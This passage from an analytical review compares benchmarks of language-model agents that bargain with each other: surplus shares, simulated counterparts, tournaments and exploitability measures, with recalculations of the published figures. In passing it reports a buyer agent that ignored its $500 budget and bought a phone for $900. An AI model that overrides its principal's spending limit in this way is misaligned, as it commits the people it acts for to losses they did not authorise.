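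According to Liang and Xu, stated patience accounts for 90% of the explained variation in how the agents divided the surplus. But their four factors (patience, model tier, level of demand and who went first) together explain only 15.4% of the variation, so patience explains about 14% of the total. The four factors don't include which specific model was playing. A rough calculation from the reported averages suggests that the choice among the nine models accounts for about 20% of the variation across all deals, and patience for about 10% on the same basis. Much of that 20% comes from Qwen3-Max alone, but the 90% figure still doesn't mean that patience explains nearly all of the variation.

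### Swapping the seller

In the equilibrium, it makes no difference which company built an agent. To see whether it does in practice, Liang and Xu had the three flagship models bargain with each other in both roles, in 1,440 negotiations. All of them ended in a deal. The table gives the buyer's share, including the results for each model against itself:

| Buyer | GPT-5.2 sells | Gemini-3-Pro sells | Qwen3-Max sells |
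|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 37.9% | 43.0% | 66.4% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 54.3% | 53.9% | 79.0% |
| Qwen3-Max | 59.1% | 61.2% | 91.4% |

When GPT-5.2 sells to Gemini, the buyer's share is 54.3%. When Gemini sells to GPT-5.2, it is 43.0%, or 11.3 points lower. Swapping roles changes the buyer's share by 7.3 points for GPT-5.2 and Qwen, and by 17.8 points for Gemini and Qwen. The benchmark is about 45% in every case.

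Liang and Xu describe Gemini as the strongest of the three when models from different companies meet, with an average of 66.7% of the surplus as a buyer. But that average includes games against Qwen, by far the weakest seller, while Qwen's average as a buyer does not. Qwen got the largest share as a buyer against each seller in the table. It also took the longest, averaging more than four rounds when buying from GPT-5.2 or Gemini, so it lost much of its gain to delay. Gemini is still ahead when results are averaged over both roles.

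More capable models had an advantage within one company's range. When GPT-5.2 bargained with the smaller GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.2 got 52.3% as the buyer, while GPT-5-mini got 35.2% in the same role. Capability didn't have the same effect across companies, since Qwen's flagship did poorly as a seller. To know how its agent will do, a firm probably has to test it in the role it will play, against the models it is likely to meet.

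### Offers that need no interpretation

These comparisons all assume that the researcher knows what the agents agreed to. Liang and Xu's agents entered quantities and payments in separate fields and could also write messages. GPT-4o mini then read each conversation to work out the final terms. A second model checked 300 negotiations and got a different payment in one, because an agent had entered the price per unit instead of the total. A search of all the negotiations found only four such mistakes, but in an order for 40 units, one makes the payment 40 times too small.

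Bergemann and colleagues' test avoids this step, because its agents make and accept offers with separate commands and the simulator can calculate both payoffs without interpreting messages. The offer command also has a field for extras, which the payoff formula leaves out. If a seller included a free helmet, neither side's calculated payoff would change.

Bergemann and colleagues used this system for a tournament of 15,000 negotiations between five models, most of them released in 2025. The simulator records every offer, so it can also measure how each agent opened and how fast it conceded. As a seller, OpenAI's o3 opened at about three times its limit, while the other models opened at about twice theirs. It then conceded faster than any other seller, got 77.0% of the surplus and closed 95.6% of the negotiations in which a deal was possible. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 72.6% with a typical opening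 offer and the slowest concessions, but it had the lowest deal rate of any seller, at 91.7%. Among buyers, Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest but had both the smallest share of the surplus (24.3%) and the lowest deal rate (86.4%).

The record also shows when an agent accepted a deal it should have refused. In listings where no price suited both sides, GPT-4.1, selling to o3, accepted a losing price 11.5% of the time.

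None of these results can be compared with Rubinstein's formula, because the agents had no discount factors and didn't know each other's limits. Without knowing those limits, agents can't find the middle of the surplus, but they can split the difference between their offers. If the bicycle seller opens at 110 and the buyer at 50, they settle at 80, but if the seller opens at 130, they settle at 90. A seller can therefore get a higher price from an agent with this habit by opening higher. This fits o3's results as a seller, although o3 differed from the other models in many ways besides its opening offers.

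A researcher could test directly whether agents meet halfway between their offers by telling both agents each other's limits and discount factors, then having the simulator choose the seller's opening price at random. In Rubinstein's equilibrium, a buyer that rejects the opening price makes the same counteroffer however high that price was. If the final price instead rises by about half of any increase in the opening price, the agents are probably meeting halfway, even if their average price matches Rubinstein's formula.

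## Negotiating against a simulated counterpart whose motives are known

When Qwen3-Max bargained with itself in Liang and Xu's experiment, the buyer took 91.4% of the surplus. That result alone doesn't show whether the model is a very good buyer or a very poor seller. Pairing it with other models helps, but this compares one bargainer of unknown skill with another and doesn't identify which decision went wrong. A seller that gets a low price may have underestimated what the buyer would pay, or estimated it correctly and conceded anyway.

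TERMS-Bench (Zhang and colleagues, May 2026) replaces one of the two negotiating models with a program. The other model, the agent being tested, haggles with it over a single price. The researchers know the program's price limit, motives and decision rules, but the agent does not. If two agents face the same program in the same scenarios and get different results, the difference must come from the agents or from chance.

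### How the program bargains

The simulator first draws three hidden facts about the counterpart: its reservation value, its urgency on a scale from 0 to 1, and its stance, which is conciliatory, neutral or aggressive. The two sides then exchange offers for up to ten rounds. Each time the agent makes an offer, the program goes through four steps:

1. It compares the price with its reservation value. It never accepts a worse price, and from round five it may walk away from one.
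2. If the price is acceptable, it accepts with a probability that rises with its own gain, its urgency and the number of rounds played. The agent's recent concessions also matter, in a way that depends on the stance.
3. If it doesn't accept, it makes a counteroffer closer to its reservation value. A neutral counterpart of medium urgency gives up about a quarter of the remaining distance, or less if the agent has been conceding quickly.
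4. It draws a tone and a posture for its message, and GPT-5.2 writes the message. GPT-5.2 can't change the decision or the price.

Suppose the allowed prices span 100 points, a buyer of medium urgency will pay up to 80, and the seller has asked for 70 in every round so far. In round five, the published formula gives a conciliatory buyer a 71% chance of accepting, a neutral one 63% and an aggressive one 50%. Holding firm works better against some stances than others, so an agent can gain by working out which one it faces.

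Those figures are for the program's mildest settings. Zhang and colleagues defined six families of counterpart by changing how strongly the program reacts to the agent and how much its messages give away:

| Family | Bargaining | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Candid | Depends mostly on its hidden facts | Hint at its stance |
| Taciturn | Same as Candid | Always neutral |
| Expressive | Reacts strongly to the agent's concessions | Hint at its stance |
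| Strategic | Same as Expressive | Always neutral |
| Stochastic | Very noisy prices | Weak, unreliable hints |
| Adversarial | Hard, with an aggressive stance 80% of the time | Always negative and pressing |

Every agent played three kinds of negotiation, 100 of each kind with each family, for 1,800 in all. A deal was possible in the first two kinds, but in the second the counterpart was more urgent than usual. In the third, no price suited both sides. The agent was the buyer in half of the negotiations and the seller in the rest, and each side opened equally often.

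### Deal rates near 100%, surplus shares far apart

The main measure is the agent's share of the surplus over the 1,200 negotiations in which a deal was possible. This is again the deal rate times the agent's share when a deal is reached. For Claude Opus 4.6, it is 0.993 × 0.699 = 0.694.

Zhang and colleagues tested 13 models, most of them frontier models of spring 2026, with reasoning set to the maximum where the model allowed it. They also ran three simple programs that moved a fixed fraction of the way towards their own limit with each offer. The table gives seven of the models and the best of the programs:

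| Agent | Deal rate | Share given agreement | Surplus share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 69.9% | 69.4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 72.1% | 68.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7% | 64.1% | 63.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 61.1% | 60.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 53.5% | 53.1% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 52.3% | 52.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 36.3% | 18.9% |
| Program conceding 30% per offer | 99.9% | 38.7% | 38.7% |

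Eleven of the 13 models closed at least 97% of the feasible negotiations, but their shares of the surplus ranged from 52.2% to 69.4%. GLM-5.1 got the best terms per deal but finished second because it closed fewer deals. GPT-4o-mini, the only older model in the set, did worse than all three programs.

The models' ranking also depends on how hard the negotiations are. Zhang and colleagues graded difficulty by the width of the zone of possible agreement, the time pressure on the agent and the counterpart's stance. In the hardest fifth of negotiations, Gemini 3.1 Pro came first with 51%, Gemma 4 31B came second with 48%, and Claude Opus 4.6 dropped to fifth with 45%.

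When no price was within both sides' limits, the agents made only one deal, by Qwen3.6-Plus. Counting deals can understate how often an agent breaks its limit, because a deal also requires a price within the program's limit, which the program never breaks. Qwen3.6-Plus offered or accepted a price beyond its own limit in 37 of the 600 negotiations of this kind, and only one of those became a deal.

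Few of the stronger agents ended these negotiations themselves. Claude Opus 4.6 ended only 5.7% of them and otherwise kept going until the program walked away or the rounds ran out. GPT-4o-mini ended every one, but also gave up on nearly half of the negotiations that could have succeeded.

### Worse results against informative messages

Candid and Taciturn counterparts follow the same bargaining rules and differ only in their messages, as do Expressive and Strategic ones. All 13 models took a smaller share from the Candid and Expressive counterparts than from the Taciturn and Strategic ones. The difference ranged from 0.9 percentage points for GPT-5.4 to 7.2 for GPT-5.5, with a median of 4.4. One would expect the models to do at least as well against the Candid and Expressive counterparts, since their messages reveal more.

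Zhang and colleagues conclude that agents overreact to tone, conceding too much to friendly messages and handling pressure badly. They reran part of the test with three models and no messages from the counterpart. When the negotiation ended in agreement, the agent's share was 4.0 points higher than before for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20, and a statistically insignificant 2.4 points higher for GPT-4o-mini.

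However, the three simple programs also lost points, and tone can't explain their losses because the programs can't read. Averaged over the same families, the published scores of the programs that conceded 1%, 10% and 30% per offer fell by 3.3, 3.9 and 0.2 points respectively. A more likely reason is that each family got its own random draw of scenarios, which all the agents shared. If the Candid and Expressive draws happened to be harder, every model would have done worse on them, so 13 losses out of 13 are much weaker evidence than they would be from 13 independent experiments.

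Some of the effect may still be real, since removing the messages seemed to help. But that comparison used about 240 negotiations per model without messages and 600 with them, and Zhang and colleagues did not match the two sets one to one. A cleaner test would replay identical scenarios and change only the messages.

Several agents, including Claude Opus 4.7, did best against the noisy Stochastic family, but this may not reflect robustness to noise, because the program never takes back a concession. When noise would raise a seller's price above its last offer, the program repeats that offer, but when noise lowers the price, the program keeps the cut. Noise therefore tends to make the program's concessions larger, which helps whoever is bargaining with it.

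### Beliefs about the counterpart

Besides making offers, the agents could report estimates of the counterpart's reservation value and urgency, and a probability for each stance. Zhang and colleagues could score these reports directly because the simulator contains the true values. They scored the stance probabilities with a version of the Brier score that adds up the squared errors and runs from 0 for a confident correct answer to 1 for a confident wrong one.

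Giving each stance a probability of one third would score 0.333. The ten models with published stance scores ranged from 0.324 (Grok 4.20, the best) to 0.364 (Doubao, the worst), and only three beat 0.333, so the models' stance predictions were essentially guesses. They estimated the reservation value better, with nine of the ten off by an average of 11 to 13 points on the 100-point price range. But the typical zone of possible agreement was only about 25 points wide, so an error of that size is around half its width.

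The overall error in the estimates stayed flat or rose over the rounds for every frontier model. This may be partly a selection effect, because the easier negotiations end early and the later rounds contain only the difficult ones. Comparing the first and last estimates within each negotiation would show whether individual agents learned anything.

Accurate estimates didn't guarantee good prices either. Grok 4.20 had the lowest overall error but took a middling 60.1% of the surplus. The estimates are self-reported, so an agent may state one belief and make offers that fit another. Other studies of stated reasoning have also looked for this mismatch.

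### Splitting the gap to the optimum

Since Zhang and colleagues wrote the counterpart's rules, they could compute a near-optimal strategy against it. They worked backward from round ten, much like the equilibrium calculations in earlier sections, but to find a best response to this program rather than an equilibrium. Judging by the published scores, this strategy takes about 90% of the surplus.

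They then tried to find out why the agents fell short of it, by running each of several models under three conditions:

- the normal condition, in which the agent has to infer everything from prices and messages;
- a condition in which each round's prompt also contains the correct probabilities for the counterpart's hidden facts, calculated from the negotiation so far;
- a condition in which the prompt states the hidden facts outright.

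The inference part of the gap is how much the agent improves on the normal condition when it is given the correct probabilities. The uncertainty part is how much further it improves when it is told the facts, and the control part is the remaining difference between the agent and the optimum. The three parts always add up to the whole gap because each starts where the previous one ends.

Suppose an agent earns 10 on average in the normal condition, 9.5 when given the probabilities and 16 when given the facts, while the optimum earns 15. The gap between the normal condition and the optimum is 5. The inference part is −0.5, or −10% of the gap, because the agent earned less with the probabilities than without them. The uncertainty part is 6.5, or 130%, and the control part is −1, or −20%, because the fully informed agent earned more than the optimum. Each part is a difference between average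 results, so it can be negative or exceed 100% of the gap.

The published results look like this (the control figure for Claude Opus 4.7 and the uncertainty figure for GPT-4o-mini follow from the parts adding up to 100%):

| Model | Inference | Uncertainty | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1% | 130% | −31% |
| Grok 4.20 | 18% | 82% | about 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18% | 53% | 29% |
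| GPT-4o-mini | −6% | 8% | 98% |

GPT-4o-mini is the clearest example of a model that struggled to decide what to do, since it barely improved when told the counterpart's limit. The stronger models improved a great deal when given the facts, but only a little when given probabilities.

The stance probabilities above were close to guesses, so a small inference part doesn't prove that the agent's own beliefs were fine. Zhang and colleagues also caution against that reading. More likely, the agents didn't know how to use the correct probabilities. Learning that a counterpart is probably conciliatory does little to help an agent that doesn't know such counterparts respond well to firmness.

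The uncertainty part isn't really the agent's fault, because even a perfect reasoner can't infer the counterpart's exact limit from a few offers. The control part is also hard to interpret for the strong models. According to the paper's appendix, the optimum is computed from probabilities, while the agent in the last condition has the facts. Claude Opus 4.7 could therefore beat the optimum just because it has more information. The optimum is also an approximation that allows only five levels of urgency and a limited set of prices. Grok 4.20's control part is near zero, which means it did about as well with the facts as the optimum did without them, so it may still have failed to use much of its information.

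A seller that knows this program's limit needs little else to capture the entire gain from a deal. If a seller asks a neutral Candid buyer of medium urgency for exactly the buyer's reservation value in every round, a deal would leave the buyer with no gain. Yet under the published formula, the buyer has about a 30% chance of accepting in round one and a 92% chance of having accepted by the end of round five. A rational buyer would have no reason to accept such an offer before the last round, and even then it would be indifferent.

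### Bargaining styles

Zhang and colleagues also sorted the models into five styles, using the path of their offers, their share given agreement and how often a deal closed at the agent's own price and not the counterpart's:

- Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, GLM-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro opened with ambitious prices and conceded slowly.
- Grok 4.20 and Doubao opened ambitiously too but conceded fast.
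- Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Qwen3.6-Plus, Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5 were in between.
- GPT-5.4 tended to drift towards the counterpart's price and accept it.
- GPT-4o-mini set a threshold and left if the counterpart didn't meet it.

In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 was selling for no less than 49.6 to a buyer who would pay up to 82.6. It asked for 88, then 83 and eventually 79, which the buyer accepted, giving Claude 89% of the surplus. In another, GPT-4o-mini was selling for no less than 30.9 to a buyer who would pay up to 51.6. It asked for 90 and quit after one counteroffer.

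The example for GPT-5.4 doesn't fit its label. As a seller with a limit of 17.8, GPT-5.4 lowered its asking price from 55 to 34.9 and then accepted 29.72 from a buyer whose limit was 29.7. The paper gives GPT-5.4's surplus share as about zero, but a seller who sells at the buyer's limit has taken the whole surplus.

No model changed category between counterpart families or between buying and selling. Zhang and colleagues report that, when the parties reached agreement, a given model's share varied less than half as much across counterpart families as shares varied between models. Much of that difference comes from GPT-4o-mini, whose share is far from those of all the other models. Without it, the variation across families is about 80% as large as the variation between models.

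The styles may still be stable, since some families are harder for every model and shift all their results together. Claude Opus 4.7 took a larger share than Doubao from every family, with or without the extra urgency. But the borders between styles look fairly arbitrary. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemma 4 31B are assigned different styles, although both took 64.1% per deal and closed similar proportions of their deals at their own price (76% and 74%).

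All the models except GPT-4o-mini also took more per deal as sellers than as buyers. The median difference across all 13 models was 3.7 points, and the largest was 13.6, for Claude Opus 4.7. Differences between buyers and sellers therefore remain even when the counterpart follows the same rules in both roles.

The best negotiating style depends on how heavily delay is penalized, and the main test doesn't penalize it. When selling and making the first offer, Doubao took about 55% of the surplus per deal in 2.1 rounds on average, while Claude Opus 4.6 took at least 75% in 4.4 rounds. If a deal lost 10% of its value each round, a 20-point lead would shrink to about four points.

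### The same program with Amazon prices

To check that the ranking didn't depend on invented prices, Zhang and colleagues tested 11 of the models on scenarios built from the price histories of 831 Amazon products. The agent now saw the product's description, usual price and historical price range. The allowed prices covered a whole product category, so the zone of possible agreement shrank from about 25% of the allowed range to 1.3%.

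The rank correlation between the two sets of surplus shares was 0.90, where 1 would mean an identical order. Without GPT-4o-mini, which was last both times, it was still about 0.87. Claude Opus 4.6 stayed first with 71.0%, while GLM-5.1 dropped from second to fifth. Kimi K2.6 lost 9.9 percentage points, Qwen3.6-Plus lost 11.2, and GPT-4o-mini fell to 8.6%. The loss from informative messages shrank for all 11 models and disappeared for three.

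None of the 11 models made a deal when no deal was possible. Zhang and colleagues suggest that realistic product information makes such cases easier to recognise, but the way they built the scenarios also reveals whether a deal is possible. When one was possible, the buyer's limit was always at or above the usual price and the seller's at or below it. When no deal was possible, it was the other way round. A buyer with a limit of $90 that saw a usual price of $100 could have known at once that no deal was possible.

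The replication is good evidence that the ranking holds for different prices, but it provides no evidence about different opponents because the counterpart was the same program.

### Things the program ignores

The program responds to the agent's prices but not to its words. None of the published rules for accepting, conceding or walking away uses the agent's messages, so flattery, insults, threats and lies don't affect the price. An agent could even announce its reservation value without getting a worse deal, though doing so against people or other models would probably hurt it badly.

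The simulated counterpart reacts to the agent only through fixed rules. For example, an aggressive counterpart concedes less to an agent that has been conceding quickly, but no counterpart estimates the agent's limit or looks for patterns in its offers. If an agent always settled by round four, a rational opponent who noticed this would hold out until then, while the program would go on conceding as usual. A high surplus share is therefore evidence of skill at bargaining with this program, and testing whether the same agent can be exploited requires an opponent that adapts.

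## Tournaments and tests of exploitability

In a round-robin tournament, every entrant bargains with every other, so an agent faces several opponents that respond to what it writes. Axelrod used the format for his prisoner's dilemma programs, and researchers at MIT Sloan recently used it for over 180,000 negotiations between AI agents. *PieArena* (2026), a benchmark that takes its cases from business-school negotiation courses, argues that competition between models is harder to game than an exam with fixed questions. It is also harder to max out, because the opponents improve as the models do. The drawback is that an agent's score depends on which other agents are in the tournament.

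### The same agents in different fields

Suppose two agents divide 10 points. A tough agent insists on 7, while a soft one prefers an even split but will settle for 3. Two tough agents never agree, so both get nothing.

| | Against a tough agent | Against a soft agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tough agent gets | 0 | 7 |
| Soft agent gets | 3 | 5 |

The winner of a tournament can depend on the mix of agents in it, even if no agent changes how it bargains. In a field that is half tough and half soft, the tough agents average 3.5 and the soft ones 4, so a tester would conclude that being soft works better. In a field of one tough agent and four soft ones, where each also plays a copy of itself, the tough agent averages 5.6 and the soft ones 4.6. With four tough agents and one soft one, the tough agents average 1.4 and the soft one 3.4.

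If a fraction *p* of the field is tough, a tough agent averages 7(1 − *p*) and a soft one averages 3*p* + 5(1 − *p*), or 5 − 2*p*. Both average 4.2 when *p* is 0.4. Tough agents do better below 40% and soft ones do better above it, so principals who kept switching to the more profitable kind would end up near that mix. At exactly 40%, nobody gains by switching, so the mix is a Nash equilibrium.

This outcome isn't particularly good. In 16% of negotiations, two tough agents meet and fail to agree. Everyone would be better off if every agent were soft, since the average payoff would be 5. But then the first principal to switch to a tough agent would get 7.

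### Turning a tournament into a game

An empirical meta-game treats the choice of agent as a move in a larger game. The players are the principals, and each one's only decision is which agent to send. The word "empirical" refers to the payoffs, which come from recorded negotiations. This suits language models well, because nobody can write down a model's bargaining strategy, but anyone can make it bargain. The analysis has four steps:

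1. Have every pair of entrants negotiate many times, including each entrant against a copy of itself.
2. Put the average payoffs in a table, with a row for each entrant and a column for each opponent.
3. Compute a Nash equilibrium of the table, which is usually a mix of entrants.
4. For each entrant, compute the regret, which is how much less a principal earns by sending it against the equilibrium mix than by sending the best entrant available.

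In the example, tough and soft agents both have a regret of zero. Suppose a third entrant, a pushover, gets 2 from tough agents and 4 from soft ones. Against the equilibrium mix it averages 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 4 = 3.2, so its regret is 1. The soft agents also finished one point behind the winner in the field of four soft agents and one tough one, but that gap came from the makeup of the field. Regret removes this source of error by scoring every agent against the equilibrium mix, which could last.

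The equilibrium can be quite sensitive to noise in the table. If the tough agent's payoff against a soft one were 6.5 instead of 7, and the soft agent got the other 3.5, the equilibrium would contain 30% tough agents instead of 40%. Researchers can estimate this uncertainty by bootstrapping. They draw a new sample of the same size from the recorded negotiations, with repeats allowed, and recompute the table, the equilibrium and the regrets. After they repeat this a thousand times, the spread of the results shows how much each regret might have differed by chance. Bootstrapping doesn't account for errors that affect every negotiation, such as a badly worded prompt.

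*CoopEval* (2026) builds a meta-game of this kind for social dilemmas such as the prisoner's dilemma. Each player chooses a language model to play for it. The benchmark compares the payoffs of every pairing with those from the underlying game's equilibrium and from full cooperation.

### A rigid opponent

Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues applied the method to agents dividing a set of items that each side valued differently. They presented the work, *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*, at a workshop of the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning. The entrants were nine language-model variants, some simple rule-based strategies and agents trained by reinforcement learning. They computed equilibria of the meta-game, estimated the uncertainty by bootstrapping, and judged the agents on regret, welfare and envy-freeness.

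Welfare is the total value that both sides get. A division is envy-free if neither side would rather have the other's items. When Ann took the book and one hat in the earlier example and Ben took the rest, her items were worth 7 to her and his would have been worth 3. Ben's items were worth 6 to him and Ann's would have been worth 4, so neither would want to swap. But one hat went to the person who valued it less, so welfare is 13 out of a possible 16. A negotiation where both sides get nothing is also envy-free, so a researcher has to read the fairness score together with welfare.

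OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o had the best combination of welfare and fairness, and were the least exploitable. A rigid strategy called Tough exposed systematic weaknesses in the Gemini and Claude models. Smithline and colleagues also varied how much strategic advice the prompts contained, and found that more advice reduced blatant mistakes. The ranking therefore applies to models with particular prompts, and better instructions could change it. All of these models are now old, so the ranking matters less than the finding that a very simple opponent could expose faults in sophisticated models.

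An agent can do badly against an opponent that won't move, either by holding out until the talks fail or by giving up things the opponent didn't need. In the first case it should concede more, and in the second less. If the two are splitting 10 points and the opponent will truly never take less than 7, the right reply is to accept 3. But an agent known to reply that way gives every principal a reason to send a rigid opponent against it.

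### Five models and 15,000 negotiations

*Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (Newsroom America, December 2026) relayed a Yale University announcement about a study of which AI model does better when two negotiate. The announcement did not name the models or the winner. The study is almost certainly the tournament that Bergemann and colleagues published in April, because the university, the number of models (five) and the number of negotiations (15,000) all match.

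The five models formed 25 pairings of buyer and seller, including each model with itself, and all 25 negotiated over the same 600 listings. This is a sound design, because every buyer meets the same five sellers and the averages are directly comparable. The table shows what each model earned as a fraction of the available surplus, counting failed talks as zero:

| Model | As buyer | As seller |
|---|---|---|
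| o3 | 46.3% | 73.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.4% | 66.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 32.1% | 54.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 33.1% | 45.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 21.0% | 54.7% |

OpenAI's o3 came first in both roles, but its results varied a lot with the opponent. It took 61.8% of the surplus per deal when buying from DeepSeek-V3 and only 32.3% when buying from a copy of itself. If every seller in a market used o3, a buyer using o3 would get about a third of the surplus, not the 46.3% in the table.

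Bergemann and colleagues ranked the models by their averages and did not compute an equilibrium, but their published shares allow a rough guess at one. When o3 was the seller, an o3 buyer took 32.3% of the surplus, and the other four buyers must have averaged about 21%. When o3 was the buyer, an o3 seller took 67.7%, and the other four sellers averaged about 49%. Unless one of the other four models was far above its average in either role, both principals would choose o3. Gemini 2.5 Flash took 11.6% when buying from o3, so a principal who chose it over o3 would give up about 21 percentage points of the surplus per deal.

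Bergemann and colleagues interpret o3's selling as price discrimination, in which a seller opens high and uses the buyer's responses to learn how much they would pay. They cite the 88.4% that o3 took from Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 67.7% from itself. But price discrimination normally means charging more to buyers who value the item more, and both buyers had the same listings and limits. The difference shows that o3 got more from worse bargainers, which it could do without learning anything about their limits.

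Their breakdown by price is better evidence for the claim. As a buyer, o3 took between 44% and 50% of the surplus in every fifth of the range of buyers' price limits, while Gemini 2.5 Flash took 17% in the lowest fifth and 30% in the highest. Bergemann and colleagues think the wider bargaining zones on expensive items make up for poor strategy. The scores depend on the choice of goods as well as the choice of opponents, and Flash would have looked worse in a tournament limited to cheap items.

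The choice of opponents affected results most clearly in the 200 listings where no price suited both sides. As a seller, GPT-4.1 accepted a losing price in 2.3% of these, averaged over its five opponents, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 1.9%. Against o3 alone, GPT-4.1's rate was the 11.5% mentioned earlier, and Flash's was 9.5%. The averages are exactly one fifth of these rates, so neither model sold at a loss to any of the other four buyers. Without o3 in the tournament, neither would have sold at a loss at all, and a tester might have concluded that they reliably keep to their limits.

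### How much an opponent could gain

Regret compares an agent with the other agents its principal could have sent. Exploitability measures what the other side could gain by tailoring its strategy to the agent. For an agent's strategy *s*, it is

*E*(*s*) = max over *t* of *u*(*t*, *s*) − *u*\*,

where *u*(*t*, *s*) is what the opponent earns by playing *t* against *s*, and *u*\* is what the opponent earns in equilibrium.

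In the example, the best reply to a soft agent is to be tough, which earns 7. The equilibrium payoff is 4.2, so the soft agent's exploitability is 2.8, even though its regret is zero. The agent's own payoff drops from 4.2 to 3, and a principal would probably care more about that loss of 1.2 than about the opponent's gain of 2.8.

The best reply to a tough agent is to be soft, which earns only 3, so a tough agent's exploitability is −1.2. Exploitability can never be negative in a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is always the other's loss. Bargaining isn't zero-sum, because the talks can fail, and an agent that is prepared to let them fail can hold its opponent below the equilibrium payoff. An agent with very low exploitability isn't necessarily a good bargainer, since two tough agents earn nothing from each other.

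Computing the formula requires a game whose equilibrium is known. *Are LLM Agents Exploitable Negotiators?*, from a workshop at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, uses auctions, markets and public goods games for this reason. It compares the models' results with the equilibrium predictions and has the models play against rational and adversarial opponents. The models conceded too much and were vulnerable to strategic pressure and to anchoring, in which an extreme first number pulls later offers towards it. They often produced inefficient outcomes even in simple games. The paper concludes that fluent negotiators can still be exploitable.

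The results against adversarial opponents are the more important half of that evidence, because departing from equilibrium can leave both players better off. Suppose two players have 10 tokens each, and every token put into a common pot returns 0.75 tokens to each player. A player loses 0.25 tokens by contributing one, so the equilibrium is to contribute nothing, and both end with 10. If both contribute everything, both end with 15. If only one does, the contributor ends with 7.5 and the other with 17.5. The contributor's exploitability is 17.5 − 10 = 7.5, even though two contributors each end with 5 more tokens than two equilibrium players. Training an agent only to minimise exploitability would therefore teach it not to cooperate.

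A stronger general model may exploit a weaker one without being instructed to. *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* (2026) covers more than 30 models in over 5,000 games and ranks them by their ratings on LMArena, a site where people vote on which of two chatbots gave the better answer. As capability rose, the agents wasted less of the joint value, but the stronger ones also took more from the weaker. The shift from fair to exploitative play happened within the range of current frontier models. Giving a model more room to reason did not reliably improve its bargaining, so a principal can't count on extra reasoning to make up for a weak agent. The gap between models mattered less in a game about negotiating a treaty than in games about dividing items or setting a shared budget.

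The loss from using a weaker agent can be a small share of the price but a large share of the surplus being bargained over. *The Art of the Automated Negotiation*, an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), reports that buyers with weaker agents paid about 2% more in simulated retail negotiations than when both agents were equally capable. If the zone of possible agreement is a tenth as wide as the price, that 2% is a fifth of the surplus. The article also describes a much costlier failure, in which an agent with a $500 budget talked the seller of a $1,000 iPhone down to $900 and bought it. The seller did not need to exploit anything, since the buyer's agent ignored its limit.

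### Opponents that nobody entered

A meta-game covers only the strategies in its table. Suppose someone enters a new agent, called a prober, in the tough-and-soft tournament. It demands 7 at first and settles for 3 only if the opponent refuses to concede, so it gets 7 from soft agents and 3 from tough ones. Against the old equilibrium mix it averages 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 7 = 5.4, well above the 4.2 that had seemed to be the maximum.

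If two probers split evenly, the new equilibrium has 40% tough agents, 60% probers and no soft ones. The soft agent now gets 3 from everyone it meets, so its regret rises from zero to 1.2, although it bargains as before. Its earlier regret of zero meant only that no entrant in the first tournament did better. Bootstrapping would not have revealed that its regret could rise this way, because it only resamples negotiations between the original entrants.

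A tournament can't establish that an agent has low exploitability. Exploitability is measured against the best of all possible opponents, so the most that any tested opponent gained is only a lower bound. Zhang and colleagues could compute a near-optimal reply to their simulated counterpart because they had written its rules. With a language model, a researcher has to search for such a reply, for example by training an opponent against the model.

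Such a search can fail even when a better opponent is within reach, as it did in training experiments by Bergemann and colleagues. They trained small Qwen3 models by reinforcement learning with GPT-4.1 as the fixed opponent. Before that stage, the 8-billion-parameter version had only learned to imitate transcripts of DeepSeek-R1 bargaining with itself. At that point, it took 40.8% of the surplus per deal as a buyer and closed about 70% of the feasible negotiations with GPT-4.1, which comes to about 28% of the available surplus. After reinforcement learning, it took 20.4% per deal, so it did worse against GPT-4.1 than before, even if it closed every deal.

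The reward explains much of this. An episode could earn up to 1.5 points for valid commands and consistent offers, but only up to 1 for surplus. Walking away from a poor deal earned no surplus points, so the model learned to close deals. A researcher who saw only the final model would have underestimated how much GPT-4.1 could lose. Researchers looking for exploits should reward the opponent mainly for its payoff and keep the best version from any stage, including before training.

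Adding an opponent to a tournament takes less work than starting again. A sixth model in the Yale tournament would require eleven new pairings, or 6,600 negotiations. The existing 15,000 would still count, provided the five original models were still available to negotiate with the new one.

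## The MIT competition: warmth, dominance and satisfaction

Unlike the Yale tournament, which gave different models the same bargaining advice, a competition at MIT used one model and let people write the advice, so any difference between agents had to come from their prompts or from chance. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) reported the results, first as a preprint and then in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in June 2026. The best-known finding is that warm agents did better than cold ones, which MIT Sloan (2026) presented as a challenge to the widespread assumption that politeness is wasted on AI.

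### One model and 451 prompts

The competition took place online in February 2025 and drew 278 people from more than 40 countries. Nearly a third said they had considerable or extensive experience of negotiating. Participants tested draft prompts in a practice environment, then submitted a prompt that had to work in any role. In the preliminary round, 254 agents bargained over the price of a used table. Participants then saw how their agents had done and could revise them. The 197 agents in the final round negotiated the price of a used chair, the terms of a job and the terms of a rental contract. The job and the rental involved several issues that the two sides valued differently.

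Every pair of agents in a round met twice in each scenario, once in each role, for a total of 180,098 negotiations. The paper says in places that each pair met once, but its totals only work with two meetings. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, which Vaccaro and colleagues chose because it was cheap and followed instructions closely. They also told it to pretend it had never learned anything about negotiation and to take all its behaviour from the participant's advice. This makes it easier to attribute results to the prompts, but agents that relied less on their instructions might have differed less from one another.

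### Scoring the prompts

Vaccaro and colleagues define warmth as being friendly and sympathetic and showing an understanding of the other side's needs. They define dominance as being assertive or forceful in pursuing one's own interests. The scales are separate, so a prompt can score high on both. GPT-4.5 scored each prompt once, from 0 to 100 on each scale.

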